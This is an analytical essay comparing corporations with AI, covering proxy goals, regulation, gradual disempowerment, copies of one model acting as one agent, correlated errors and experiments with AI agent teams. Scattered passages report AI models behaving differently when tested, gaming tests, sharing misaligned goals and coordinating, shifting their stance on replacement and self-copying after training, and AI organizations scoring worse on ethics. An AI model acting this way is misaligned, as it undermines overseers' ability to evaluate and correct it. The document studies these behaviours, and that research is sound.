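| Independent plans | Average value of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 million |
| 10 | 13.1 million |
| 100 | 15.0 million |
| 1,000 | 16.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 19.7 million |

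A thousand planners raise the value by 65 percent, and increasing their number to a million adds only another 3.2 million. Even these figures are optimistic, because managers may not be able to tell which plan is best. If their errors in judging plans vary as much as the plans' quality, the plan they choose out of 1,000 will be worth about 14.6 million on average. The result is the same if managers judge perfectly but half of the variation in quality is common to all the plans, as it might be if the planners had the same training.

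A firm is also limited to plans that somebody thinks of and somebody with authority recognizes as good. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, but that helped it win the game. If a junior employee at a company of Go players had suggested that move, their seniors would almost certainly have rejected it.

This ceiling is not strict, because a firm can sometimes test an idea that nobody understands. A drug company can give a compound to 2,000 patients and find that it works, even if all its chemists expected it to fail. People can also combine their ideas into something none of them could have conceived alone, such as an airliner. But testing is slow and expensive, and nobody can run a trial of a merger or a war. For such plans, a corporation is limited to roughly the ideas its leaders can recognize as good,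 while a quality superintelligence could go further. So living with corporations has not given people experience of being outwitted by something much cleverer than any human, which is what people who worry about AI have in mind. Chiang's complaint about corporations still holds, because a company doesn't need exceptional intelligence to sell people something addictive.

### Power without superior intelligence

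Runciman would object that what matters is "superagency", the ability to make things happen on a scale that no individual could, rather than intelligence. On his reading of Hobbes, the state has superagency but is no smarter than its members, and Hobbes even thought that groups tend to be more stupid than individuals. Large corporations have superagency too. An insurer disputing a claim has lawyers on salary, has fought the same kind of case hundreds of times and can wait ten years, while the claimant needs the money within months.

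Corporations have used this power with serious results. According to O'Reilly, Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, successfully lobbied to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors and marketed the drug as non-addictive. Tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. A clever person could have thought of any of these plans.

Superagency supports the analogy. It also supports Chiang's view that corporations deserve attention now, and it strengthens Grace's case by showing that humanity has survived entities with more power than a human and less concern for people. Grace also doubts that intelligence alone decides who wins, since elephants do not rule gnats and very intelligent people do not run the world.

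But if power is what matters, corporations are the wrong sample. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the US and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company. The most powerful AI systems would pose the greatest risk, so they should be compared with the most powerful human organizations. The record of those organizations is worse. It includes two world wars and several genocides, and states now have weapons that Runciman thinks could kill everyone.

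Survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If nuclear-armed states had a 1 percent chance each year of destroying civilization, the chance of getting through 80 years would still be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent. A long record without catastrophe rules out a high yearly risk, but it is compatible with a lower one that most people would still find alarming.

### What corporations pursue

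The analogy assumes that corporations pursue a goal the way a paperclip maximizer does, but its supporters disagree about what the goal is. Stross says it is revenue, Chiang emphasizes growth and monopoly, and O'Reilly says it is profit and shareholder value. These goals can conflict. A shop that sold ten-dollar bills for nine dollars would have enormous revenue, but it would lose money on every sale and go bankrupt. Stross also says that corporations have several agendas, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

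Share value, the usual candidate for a corporation's goal, also differs from shareholders' interests. Suppose a chemical company saves 10 million dollars a year by releasing untreated waste into a river. Someone who owns one hundred-thousandth of the company gains 100 dollars, but if they live downstream and spend 400 dollars on bottled water, they are 300 dollars worse off. Or suppose a pension fund owns 5 percent of each of two rival cement companies, and one adds 30 million dollars to its own value in a way that takes 50 million from the other's. The fund loses 1 million dollars, while the managers of the more aggressive company collect a bonus. Share price is a proxy, like the measure that misdirected Wells Fargo, and pursuing it can harm the shareholders it is supposed to benefit.

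Corporations therefore resemble the feared AI in one respect: both may pursue a number that no longer reflects what anyone wants. This supports Chiang but complicates O'Reilly's proposal. Companies often try to control executives by paying them in shares, but O'Reilly observes that this rewards the people who are supposed to restrain the corporation for pursuing the same number it does.

Researchers who worry about AI expect a coherent agent to seek survival, money and influence whatever it is trying to do, because these help achieve almost any goal. According to Arbital, corporations do this only some of the time. Some fight to survive, while others behave as if their executives were too lazy to compete. Directors may pass up a profit because they fear personal liability or have other priorities in their lives, and nobody in the company will do whatever it takes to protect its goal.

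If superintelligent AI were perfectly coherent, it would differ greatly from corporations, and Grace's argument would be much weaker. But Grace does not think that economic pressure necessarily favours such AI. She imagines systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They forecast sales and plan strategy, but they do not develop technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because their designers never gave them that pattern of behaviour. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules predictably to those who advance the company's success in unexpected ways, and they might prefer the same in software. In their degree of coherence, corporations may therefore be a better model of the AI that companies would want to buy than of a hypothetical, perfectly coherent AI.

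### Improving themselves

A corporation can reorganize its departments, buy better tools and train its staff. New accounting methods greatly improved the management of DuPont and General Motors. But a corporation cannot redesign the brains of its employees, which do nearly all of its thinking. Arbital adds that most corporations show little interest in improving even the parts they could change. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. Attempts to improve a corporation often produce more regulations instead.

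An AI system could improve its own program, and each improvement could help it find the next. It could also add copies of itself instead of recruiting strangers as a corporation does, though it is uncertain whether the copies would cooperate as smoothly as Arbital assumes. The analogy fails here, and experience with corporations gives little idea of what such a process would be like.

Grace replies that a feedback loop can be slow. Technology has helped to improve technology for centuries without a sudden explosion. That is a good reason to measure how fast AI contributes to AI research, but it does not make corporations better evidence about it. The speed of AI improvement also affects O'Reilly's proposal, because a safety rule that suited a company last year will usually still suit it this year, while a rule written for one version of an AI system may not suit the next.

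### Who can stop them

Every corporation has to deal with rivals, trading partners, governments and the public. Arbital stresses that these consist of people who think as fast as the corporation's own staff and are no less intelligent. No company has ever had a long lead over everyone else put together. An AI that improved itself quickly might gain one, because a two-month head start over a rival project could give it time for years of thinking.

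Outside checks also work because they can apply to individuals within a company. Suppose a crime would earn a company 100 million dollars, with a 10 percent chance of discovery and a fine of 200 million. The expected fine is 20 million, so a company that acted as a single profit-maximizing agent would commit the crime. But the manager who has to arrange it would receive a bonus of 1 million and face a 10 percent chance of prison, and would pay 20 million to avoid prison. The expected cost to the manager is 2 million, twice the bonus, so the manager refuses. The company behaves better than a coherent agent would because its members' interests differ from its own.

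It is unclear what could replace prison as a deterrent for an AI. A government could shut a system down or delete it, but the threat deters the system only if it believes the threat and cares about its future. A system that cares a great deal about its future also has a reason to resist.

O'Reilly's own proposals rely less on punishment. He would require developers to register every AI model above a certain level of power, just as companies have to register. Developers would also have to submit to regular audits and disclose how they manage their models. He suggests drawing on existing templates for describing a model's training data, performance and risks. Over time, these disclosures could develop into something like the accounting principles that govern financial reports in the United States.

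Much of this also applies to AI. An auditor needs records, and software can keep better records than a bank branch. In one way an AI model is easier to inspect than a company, because an auditor can give it the same case a thousand times with small changes, whereas a banker would remember the first visit. The results could still be misleading if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

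The proposal is weaker in assuming that such tools have worked on corporations. O'Reilly largely concedes that they often fail, and presents his suggestions as lessons from failure. He wants AI developers to balance several goals from the start, and he argues that companies will build their own objectives into their AI unless those objectives change.

Stross describes two ways regulators fail. Industries capture them, partly because the people who understand a complex technology usually come from the companies that sell it. Regulators also act too late. The European Union's rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but it took effect in 2011, when companies had other ways to track people. Uber was about eight years old and had spread around the world when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross concludes that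 such checks would work even worse on true AIs, which develop too fast for the law.

He therefore draws nearly the opposite lesson to O'Reilly's, although both start from the same comparison. They disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Registration and audits suit a model that a company has finished training and sells for a year, but they would do little about a system that could change itself, or act on a large scale, between inspections.

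### Staff who refuse

Corporations seldom act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once. According to Arbital, a board of directors could conceivably manoeuvre itself into pressing a button that destroys everyone, including its own members. But even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips, whereas an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no such objection.

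Refusal can also limit smaller crimes, because most of them require several people's help. If a fraud requires 40 employees and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. If software takes over most of the work and the fraud requires only four people, the chance that nobody reports it rises to 81 percent.

This restraint is real but easy to overestimate. People who work together do not decide independently, and a manager can dismiss the first to complain. Thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened false accounts, and ordinary soldiers and officials have carried out genocides. Employees restrain an organization most reliably when its plans would hurt them or their families. Human extinction would always do so, which is probably the best single answer to Grace's question about why corporations have not destroyed the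 world. For the same reason, the record of corporations is weakest as evidence about an entity whose parts would not be hurt by human extinction.

### When software replaces the staff

Corporations may be losing this restraint. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people fairly well largely because these systems could not function without people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems need their labour and money. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national income, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. A café, for example, sells coffee that people like because they have wages to spend, and they have wages because employers need their work.

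If AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike has no effect on a company without workers. A company that insists on close human supervision will make decisions more slowly than its rivals and lose business to them, so managers who would prefer to keep people in charge may feel they can't. As wages fall, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people remain well off but lose their share of influence, from an extreme one, in which AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

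They make the same argument about states. Suppose a government raises 90 of every 100 dollars from taxes on wages. A policy that cuts wages by a tenth costs it 9 dollars, so it has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If it raises only 5 dollars from wages and the rest from the profits of AI companies, the same policy costs it 50 cents. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse.

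In this account, an organization can drift away from human interests without any AI rebelling. Each system may follow its instructions exactly, much as Merton's officials could all follow the rule and defeat its purpose. People also cannot simply rely on one institution to correct another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby the state to permit it. If the state responds by taxing AI to support everyone, it no longer depends on its citizens, who now rely on it for their income.

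The comparison with oil states is suggestive but incomplete. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it also still relies on its citizens' work and taxes. Institutions built beforehand may therefore outlast the incentives that produced them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for a third of their work, much of the argument would no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues show how people could lose influence, but they do not estimate how likely this is or how long it would take.

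Their argument nevertheless changes all three conclusions. If AI runs the corporations, Chiang's worry about corporations and Bostrom's worry about AI become parts of one problem. Runciman similarly thinks that states and corporations are still bound by their human make-up but that thinking machines may free them from it. Grace's evidence becomes less relevant as companies replace people with AI, because the corporations that humanity has survived were staffed by people.

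*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether AI should have legal personality, argues that corporations are not a sound precedent because people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human managers and shareholders. Limited liability already encourages owners to take risks at other people's expense, and giving AI similar protection would make this worse.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful. It discusses "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would hold resources and answer for what they do. Badly governed A-corps would waste their money and computing power and go out of business. The survivors would pursue a coherent set of goals, generally those of the AI agents in senior positions, and courts could influence these A-corps by taking resources away.

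Competition of this kind may well favour coherence, but it favours alignment only if the penalties are large enough. Suppose evading a safety rule saves an A-corp 5 million dollars a year, and a regulator has a one in ten chance of catching it and fining it 20 million. The expected fine is 2 million, so the A-corp gains 3 million a year over an honest competitor. A human manager in the same position might still refuse for fear of prison. An A-corp would comply only if the fine were much larger or its AI agents refused for reasons of their own.

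## Why copies of one AI model might, or might not, act as one agent

An A-corp's whole staff could be instances, or running copies, of one AI model. Every instance has the same weights (the numbers fixed during training), but each has its own task and its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and messages it works from. Human firms need offices, rules and bonuses to make different people act alike. Copies start out alike, so a firm made of them might need these much less to act as one agent.

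### What copying could fix

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy run by emulations of human brains, which firms could copy with their memories and habits. A firm would train one worker and then make many copies, and it would usually copy whole teams together. Hanson expected the copies of one person, which he called a clan, to trust each other more than families or identical twins do today.

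The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied similar reasoning to AI models in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He suggested that Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which would make the company much more like the product of a single mind. Patel was only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly described how such firms would work.

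If the copies wanted the same things, several causes of incoherence would disappear. For example, copies that ranked the options identically and were equally patient would avoid the voting cycles and abandoned plans described earlier.

Copies also have no careers or families to put before the firm. Patel concludes that AI employees would work only for the company's profit, so the firm would not need bonuses or sales targets to motivate them. But training can reward a proxy measure just as a bonus scheme can, and every copy would then have the same flaw.

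Copying one good worker would also reduce noise. If the insurance company in the earlier example used copies of a single underwriter, the standard deviation of its prices would fall from about 2,236 dollars to 1,000. The staff test would also become easier to pass, because a new copy starts with everything the old one knew. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why outstanding companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that they are made up of people, and people cannot be copied.

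Communication might improve most of all. Human hierarchies lose information at every level, but Patel expects instances to share their internal states directly, with almost no misunderstanding, and a central instance to absorb what all the others have learned. A footnote to the essay adds that firms might still prefer to limit how much instances send one another, because having to be brief forces the sender to work out what matters. Simon defended hierarchy on similar grounds.

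One conflict of interest, between shareholders and executives, would get worse in Patel's firm. The AI executives would know everything about the company, while the shareholders would know almost nothing, so the shareholders would find it harder than they do today to check whose interests the executives were serving.

Hanson also worried that copies would be loyal to their clan instead of their employer. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, he pointed out that industrial economies gave up much of the cooperation within family clans because strong clans discouraged people from moving to new cities and jobs and from dealing fairly with outsiders. For the same reasons, he expected firms of emulated minds to avoid relying too heavily on any one clan. If a firm failed to do this, shifting coalitions of clans might dominate its politics. Each clan could then be highly coherent, while the firm as a whole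 was the kind of coalition that Cyert and March described.

### Same training, different tasks

Copies of a model can have the same values and still work against each other. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each ask a copy of the same model to negotiate the rent. Training has disposed both copies to get a good deal for their user, so the landlord's copy pushes the rent up and the tenant's pushes it down.

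Training seems to give models from one developer a common character. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in strategic games. Four leading models from Anthropic had cooperation rates between 69.0 and 71.5 percent, while OpenAI's two newest small models had rates between 1.5 and 6.3 percent. But these rates measure how a model treats its partners, not what each instance is trying to achieve.

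According to *How to Count AIs*, an AI agent's goals also depend on the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests and the agent's accumulated memories. Copies share their training but may share none of these other influences. Three copies advising the ministry's three officials could therefore reach the conflicting rankings of headquarters sites that produced a cycle, and the voting theorems would apply to them after all.

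On Pettit's account, the members of a group agent also need a procedure for making further plans together. A million instances answering a million customers behave alike, but they have no such procedure, and each does what its own customer asks. A firm could supply a procedure by giving the instances roles and a manager. Anthropic reports that AI agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

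### Errors that copies share

A firm could ask many instances for the same judgment and average their answers. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Let v be the variance of one judgment's error from case to case, and p the correlation between the errors of any two judgments. The variance of the sum of n judgments contains v once for each judgment and pv once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

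[nv + n(n − 1)pv]/n² = v(p + (1 − p)/n).

As the firm adds instances, (1 − p)/n shrinks toward zero but p stays where it is.

| Judgments averaged | Variance if p = 0 | Variance if p = 0.5 | Variance if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | v | v |
| 10 | 0.1v | 0.55v | 0.91v |
| 100 | 0.01v | 0.505v | 0.901v |

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same derivation to calculate that n correlated judgments do as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)p) independent ones, where p is the correlation between judgments. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred instances do about as well as two independent ones.

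Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of the same model. They gave 15 fairly small models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically reduced the error by only 1.7 percent. If the copies had been right on average about each question, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74 percent.

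The copies had not influenced one another. Their answers to any one question varied independently around the model's typical answer, which was often badly wrong. For example, all the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

Debating their answers made teams of copies more coherent but hardly more capable. Debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 percent but left the error the copies shared almost unchanged. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams of copies, although no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

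Models from different developers also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

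If copies of a model make similar errors, they are poor at catching each other's mistakes, which is a weakness in a committee. In an office, the same similarity means that a claimant gets much the same answer whichever copy handles the file, so copies do well on the same-case test. Human officials with common training face a milder version of this trade-off.

Whether copies decide alike also affects the chance that one of them refuses to take part in a crime. In the earlier example, 40 employees each have a 5 percent chance of reporting the fraud and decide independently, so the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent. If 40 instances each have the same 5 percent chance but always decide alike, the chance of a report is only 5 percent. Instances with different contexts would not decide exactly alike, so the figure would lie in between. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the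 same”* adds that models with a shared training history might have similar misaligned goals, which would make them more inclined to coordinate.

### When every copy makes the same choice

Some tasks require the members of a group to do different things, and identical agents can be bad at them. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 instances of a GPT model choose between two roads each day. If n agents took a road, the trip took 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent knew the rules and its own recent travel times.

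When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The average rose to 95 minutes after the researchers added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road.

About 96 percent of the agents now used the same road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. In one run, 89 percent of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, though such explanations may not reveal how a model decides. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Hardly any switched, and the road was still jammed after 100 days.

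People did much better, with all twelve human groups (240 people) staying close to an even split, including those that received the warning. Claude Haiku and Gemini moved in the same direction as the GPT agents but did not get completely stuck on one road. Neither did the GPT model when the researchers turned on its reasoning.

Giving the agents different information helped. In groups of 20, each agent received either the warning or the previous day's travel times. Trips took 71 minutes when nobody got the warning, 65 when five agents did, and 95 when all 20 did. The warned agents avoided the emptier road while most of the others chose it, and the two mistakes partly cancelled out.

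Each of these agents aimed for a short trip for itself, so the experiment did not test copies with a common goal. But even if all 50 had aimed to minimize the group's total travel time, none of them could have worked out which road to take from that goal alone.

Ezaki and colleagues tested a remedy in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Nine agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, and any jobs beyond those limits were not completed. An outdated report listed A as broken, but the agents also saw a record of a recent success there.

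With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent that gave a valid answer chose A. Each had drawn the right conclusion from the evidence, but the group completed only about six jobs because B stood idle. Seven agents at A and two at B would have completed eight. Agents that see the same text respond with the same probabilities, so the best they could do without coordination would be for each to choose A about 74 percent of the time, which would complete 7.4 jobs on average.

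The researchers then gave each agent a different random number without saying what it was for. The average for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25. In a related test, Sol agents with numbers below 0.7 never chose B, while two thirds of those with higher numbers did. When all nine agents saw the same number, the average fell to 5.12, because whole groups made the same choice. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also did better with different numbers, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time.

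Haiku needed an explicit rule to divide its copies between A and B. When the instructions sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all the others to A, it completed 7.46 of the eight jobs on average. A manager who assigned two of the agents to B by name would have got all eight done. In a human office, Weber's fixed competences divide the work in this way. Rules and offices make different people act alike, and identical agents also need them to take on different tasks.

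### Longer reasoning and less predictable errors

Instances of one model do not always make the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence, which they define as the share of error that varies between attempts, in leading models of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. They asked each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety.

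The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This may be partly because harder questions need longer reasoning, but the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Larger models made more consistent errors than small models on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less.

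Averaging several answers made the errors more consistent. For o4-mini on science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias did not change. A model with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 12 has a total error of 16 and an incoherence of 0.75. Averaging 12 independent answers cuts the variance to 1, the total error to 5 and the incoherence to 0.2. With 1,200 answers, the total error is 4.01, almost all of it bias.

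Pooling the answers of many instances reduces random error but cannot correct an aim that every instance shares. If training has taught a model to write code that passes the tests instead of code that works, its instances will tend to do so on most tasks, and a vote among them will make the group do so more reliably than a single instance would. Many actions also cannot be pooled. A firm can average 30 estimates of a supplier's costs, but when it pays the supplier, it acts once and has only one result.

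If a model's errors average out to zero over all the questions, and this measure of incoherence uses squared error, then incoherence equals 1 − p, where p is the correlation between copies. This is because p is the share of the error that all copies have in common. Any overall bias makes the incoherence lower. The small models that estimated quantities had a correlation of about 0.91, so their incoherence was typically 0.09 at most. On long reasoning tasks, by contrast, Hägele and colleagues found that most of the error was variance. Whether copies fail together or separately therefore depends heavily on the task.

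Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that they measured how consistent the mistakes were rather than how coherent the goals were. For example, a chess player may lose ten games in ten different ways while trying to win every one.

The essay similarly criticizes an experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably. The essay argues that the smaller models missed the target because they weren't capable enough to reach it, so their errors are not evidence of what a capable system would aim at.

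One of the researchers accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. The researcher proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The finding about longer reasoning still holds despite the objection, but it concerns noise. To measure the coherence of a model's goals, researchers would have to block its usual route to a result and see whether its instances reached the same result in other ways.

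### Which copies count as one agent

Any claim that copies act as one agent also depends on where one agent ends and the next begins. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets Claude speed up its internet connection. The instance makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and work alongside a group of cheap agents built on a third model. Three months later, the FBI visits the household because the new connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. The 18 instances of Claude might be one agent, since they began as identical copies, or 18 agents, since each had its own task and memory.

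Whether copies act as one agent matters legally because a penalty deters an agent only if it hurts that agent's goals. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identification, which links each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out lasting units with coherent goals of their own. Thick identification is much harder because goals do not reliably belong to a single chip, model or instance. The instances in a cluster may share a single goal, or they may compete.

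The boundary of an A-corp would be drawn around its money and computing power. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and no action would count as the company's without it. An AI manager who held the certificate could let other AIs act in the company's name, but would risk losing the company's assets to any that did not share the manager's goals. *How to Count AIs* therefore predicts that managers would test every new subordinate they create. Managers would not need these tests if copies could rely on having the same goals.

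*The Pando Problem* suggests other ways to draw the boundary of an individual. One can treat each conversation with a model as a separate individual, whose personality may disappear when the conversation ends, or treat all the conversations together as a single individual.

Training can change what a model describes as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained versions of five models on 1,200 short dialogues each. Depending on the version, the dialogues identified "I" with the model's weights, the running instance, the family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or recommendations for action. The researchers then told each version about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was itself.

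Before this training, the models answered yes less than 1 percent of the time. Afterwards, the rate was 70 percent for versions that identified with their weights, 80 percent for those that identified with their goal, 83 percent for those that identified with their preferences, and zero for those that identified with the running instance.

The training also affected the models' choices. The original models agreed to let an identical deployment replace them 47 percent of the time. Versions that identified with their weights agreed 74 percent of the time, but only 18 percent if the replacement was an unrelated model. Those that identified with their goal agreed to an identical replacement 95 percent of the time. Their training defined "I" by that goal, so the term would also cover another company's model with the same goal, but not a copy with a new one.

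These were answers to written scenarios, so they do not establish that the instances would cooperate on a real task. They do suggest that identical weights are not enough to make copies treat each other as one agent, and that a developer could encourage this attitude with a little training, perhaps by accident. Encouraging it might have side effects. Hao and Ho asked the models whether to approve a complete copy of the current deployment that would not improve performance on any task. The original models approved it 15 percent of the time, and the versions that identified with their weights approved it 53 percent of the time.

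## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

Some researchers have given teams of AI agents tasks such as building a web browser, advising an imaginary bank or booking patients into a simulated clinic. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a team an AI organization if its members have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. Most of the teams in these experiments borrow a feature of human organizations, such as a manager, a reviewer or a written procedure, so the results help show which of these features also work with AI agents.

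### Managers, workers and a judge

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the software company Cursor first ran a team of AI agents without managers. The agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Each had to lock the file while changing it, so that two agents wouldn't take the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, so twenty of them produced only as much as two or three would.

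A lock like this limits how much a team of any size can do. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes of work and 5 minutes of holding the lock. One agent finishes four tasks an hour. Since only one agent can hold the lock at a time, no team can finish more than twelve an hour, the most that three agents could finish.

Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler check, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The company then separated the roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and they could appoint other planners below them to handle particular areas. Workers finished one task at a time without thinking about the whole project, much as Simon's clerks took their goals from above. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Organized this way, hundreds of agents spent close to a week writing a browser of more than a million lines. In another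 project, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own product from one programming framework to another.

More structure did not always help. Cursor dropped an "integrator" that checked quality and resolved conflicts, because it delayed workers who could resolve conflicts themselves. In later work, according to The Decoder, planners blocked one another with competing edits, so the company added a neutral agent to resolve conflicts.

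These are a company's accounts of its own system, and it changed models and instructions along the way. Lin thought the wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice of model. *Towards self-driving codebases* acknowledges that the browser was a research project whose code the company expected to have flaws. Large projects don't necessarily need hundreds of agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini used 16 agents to write a 100,000-line program that could compile the Linux operating system, for about 20,000 dollars.

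Hierarchy made less difference in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams, others were given prescribed roles, and others had a chief executive whose assignments everyone had to follow. The games were bad in every case, with confusing controls and a pace too fast for people. Anthropic attributed this to the models' poor taste in games, which a manager built on the same model would share.

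Anthropic had a similar experience with a real shop in its office, described in *Project Vend* (2025). The shopkeeper, a version of Claude, gave away too much, so the company appointed another AI agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the executive tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. The shop began to make money, possibly despite the executive's decisions. A manager can divide work that nobody else is dividing, but a manager that is a copy of the worker is poorly placed to correct the worker's judgment.

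### When a team does worse than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures under more controlled conditions. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. Team members worked separately, reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or had both an orchestrator and some direct contact with each other.

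The best structure depended on whether the agents could divide the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35 percent of the time and a team with an orchestrator succeeded 63 percent of the time, because its members could search news and company filings at once. In a planning task based on Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57 percent of the time, the best kind of team 35 percent and the worst 17 percent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and finished in three steps. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the work.

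On the other four tasks, the best kind of team beat the single agent by 9 percent at most. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower success once a single agent could complete more than about 45 percent of the tasks alone, because there was less to gain and messages still used up the budget. Ordinary office tasks were an exception. A single agent already succeeded 63 percent of the time, but teams that debated as equals reached 66 percent. If the tendency holds for newer models than those tested, teams will become less useful for today's tasks, although companies will probably give them harder ones.

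Having someone check the work also helped. Kim and colleagues estimated from transcripts how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, teams whose members worked separately scored 17.2 and teams with an orchestrator scored 4.4. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did, so a score of 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. Nobody counted the separate agents' votes or compared their answers, so they were not a committee in Sah and Stiglitz's sense.

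Adding agents eventually costs more than it saves. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* studied teams that build web applications.

This 2026 paper found that each agent used the fewest tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in teams of about eight. In larger teams, the extra tokens used for coordination cancelled out the reduction.

These results are about capability, so a team that fails more often at making a stone wall may still be trying to make one just as steadily.

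### Divided work and dropped limits

Shen, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also measured alignment. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to AI organizations, all built on Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to advise a client whose request invited misconduct. The researchers based these tasks on misconduct punished by ten United States agencies, such as Wells Fargo's creation of false accounts. In the other two, a software team had to write a program to recommend news articles or decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

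An AI model graded the consultants' proposals twice, once as entries in a business competition and once against principles from the constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave. The programs were easier to score because the researchers could run them and count the misinformation they recommended or the sepsis cases they missed. On average, the organizations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics.

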